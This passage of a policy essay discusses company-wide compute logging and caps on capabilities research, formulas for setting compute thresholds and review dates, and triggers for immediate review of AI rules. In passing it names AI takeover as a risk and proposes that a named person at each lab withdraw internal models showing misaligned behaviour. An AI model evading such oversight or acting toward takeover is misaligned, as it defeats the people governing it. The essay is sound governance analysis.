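If regulators can learn little about a developer from a single training run, they could look at everything the developer's chips do. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a system in which each company logs every job, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. The company converts the hours into a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Every two weeks, it might publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't classify as capabilities research. An outside auditor checks the report.

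In the example, capabilities research uses 64% of a company's compute. The log would include both the training run and the experiments leading up to it, so a frontier model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would no longer escape notice.

Dean and Larsen would also cap capabilities research at a share of each company's compute. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to set up a more durable agreement.

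Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on algorithmic progress. Cutting research compute from 64% to 15% while keeping labour constant would slow progress to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52%, of its original speed. Tenfold progress a year would become about 3.3-fold. The slowdown would be greater if the cap also reduced the compute available to AIs that do research, since they are part of the labour.

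Companies could cheat by renting computers elsewhere or labelling capabilities work as safety research. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, and estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows.

They published the proposal quickly and say they aren't very confident in any one detail, but parts of it are already close to practice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute and describes plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems. Company-wide tracking seems a better way to oversee known leaders than counting the operations in each run, but it wouldn't detect a hidden cluster or someone running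 downloaded weights.

### Setting the review date

A review should come early enough for any rule change to take effect before the restriction fails. The latest safe date is the low estimate of the restriction's working life minus the time needed to change the rule. In the fast case above, the threshold fails in month 5. The EU's ordinary procedure takes about nine months, so officials would have had to start four months before the model launched.

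Setting a lower initial threshold gives regulators more time, but the slower the procedure for changing it, the lower it has to be. Suppose a change takes L years to come into effect and reviews are V years apart. To stay ahead of progress until the next change takes effect, the threshold must start no higher than the compute the dangerous capability needs today divided by m × g^(L + V), where g is the yearly factor of progress and m is the gain from a better scaffold. The table assumes reviews every six months, twentyfold progress a year, a threefold scaffold gain and a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today.

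| Who changes the threshold | Delay | Margin needed | Highest safe threshold today |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official with power to act | 1 month | 17-fold | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| European Commission, ordinary procedure | 9 months | 127-fold | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| California's legislature | 13.5 months | 390-fold | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

Giving a named official this power therefore also helps small developers, because the threshold can safely be higher and cover fewer harmless models. California's legislators removed such a power from SB 53. On these assumptions, they would need a threshold about 23 times lower to compensate.

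An official with this power could misuse it, for example to punish a company the government dislikes. One safeguard would be to let the official tighten the rule only for all developers at once, and only for six months unless legislators confirmed the change. Loosening the rule would still require the ordinary procedure. A mistaken loosening is harder to correct, because a developer might publish the weights of a dangerous model before anyone restored the rule.

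Access limits need earlier reviews. If open-weight models trail closed models by three months and changing customer screening takes two weeks, the first review should come no later than ten weeks after launch. Fixed review dates are less useful for a goal-free design. The developer should review it before giving anyone new access, training it on the results of its actions or connecting it to a program that acts.

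Scheduled reviews can still come too late if progress speeds up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. If the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress doubled in the same way, threefold progress a year would become ninefold and a threshold's working life would halve. Regulators should therefore also decide in advance which events will trigger an immediate review:

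- An open-weight model matches the restricted model on a private test of the dangerous skill, or someone steals the restricted model's weights.
- A model trained below the threshold reaches the danger level.
- A leading developer reveals that its models took much less compute than regulators had assumed.
- A new scaffold, or a sharp fall in the price of running models, raises scores on the dangerous skill by a preset amount.
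- Someone publishes a working method for turning the restricted predictor into an agent.

IFP, an American policy institute, proposes a similar "if-then" approach to slowing automated AI research. Analysts would set thresholds for the activities likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, policy would encourage it to move computing and staff to other work, such as new applications of existing models. Agreeing on the response beforehand saves time and makes it harder for a company to argue that its case is an exception.

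Each trigger also needs someone responsible for watching for it who can directly contact whoever can change the rule. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies put a named person in charge of responding to evidence of misaligned behaviour, with the power to withdraw internal models that seem too risky. That person could act within hours, while even a fast regulator might take weeks.

Reviews should be able to end a restriction as well as tighten it. Once an open-weight model is as capable as a closed one, screening the closed model's customers mostly inconveniences honest users, because determined attackers can use the open model. The closed model's developer might do better to keep light checks that deter casual misuse and move its screening staff to its next, more capable model.
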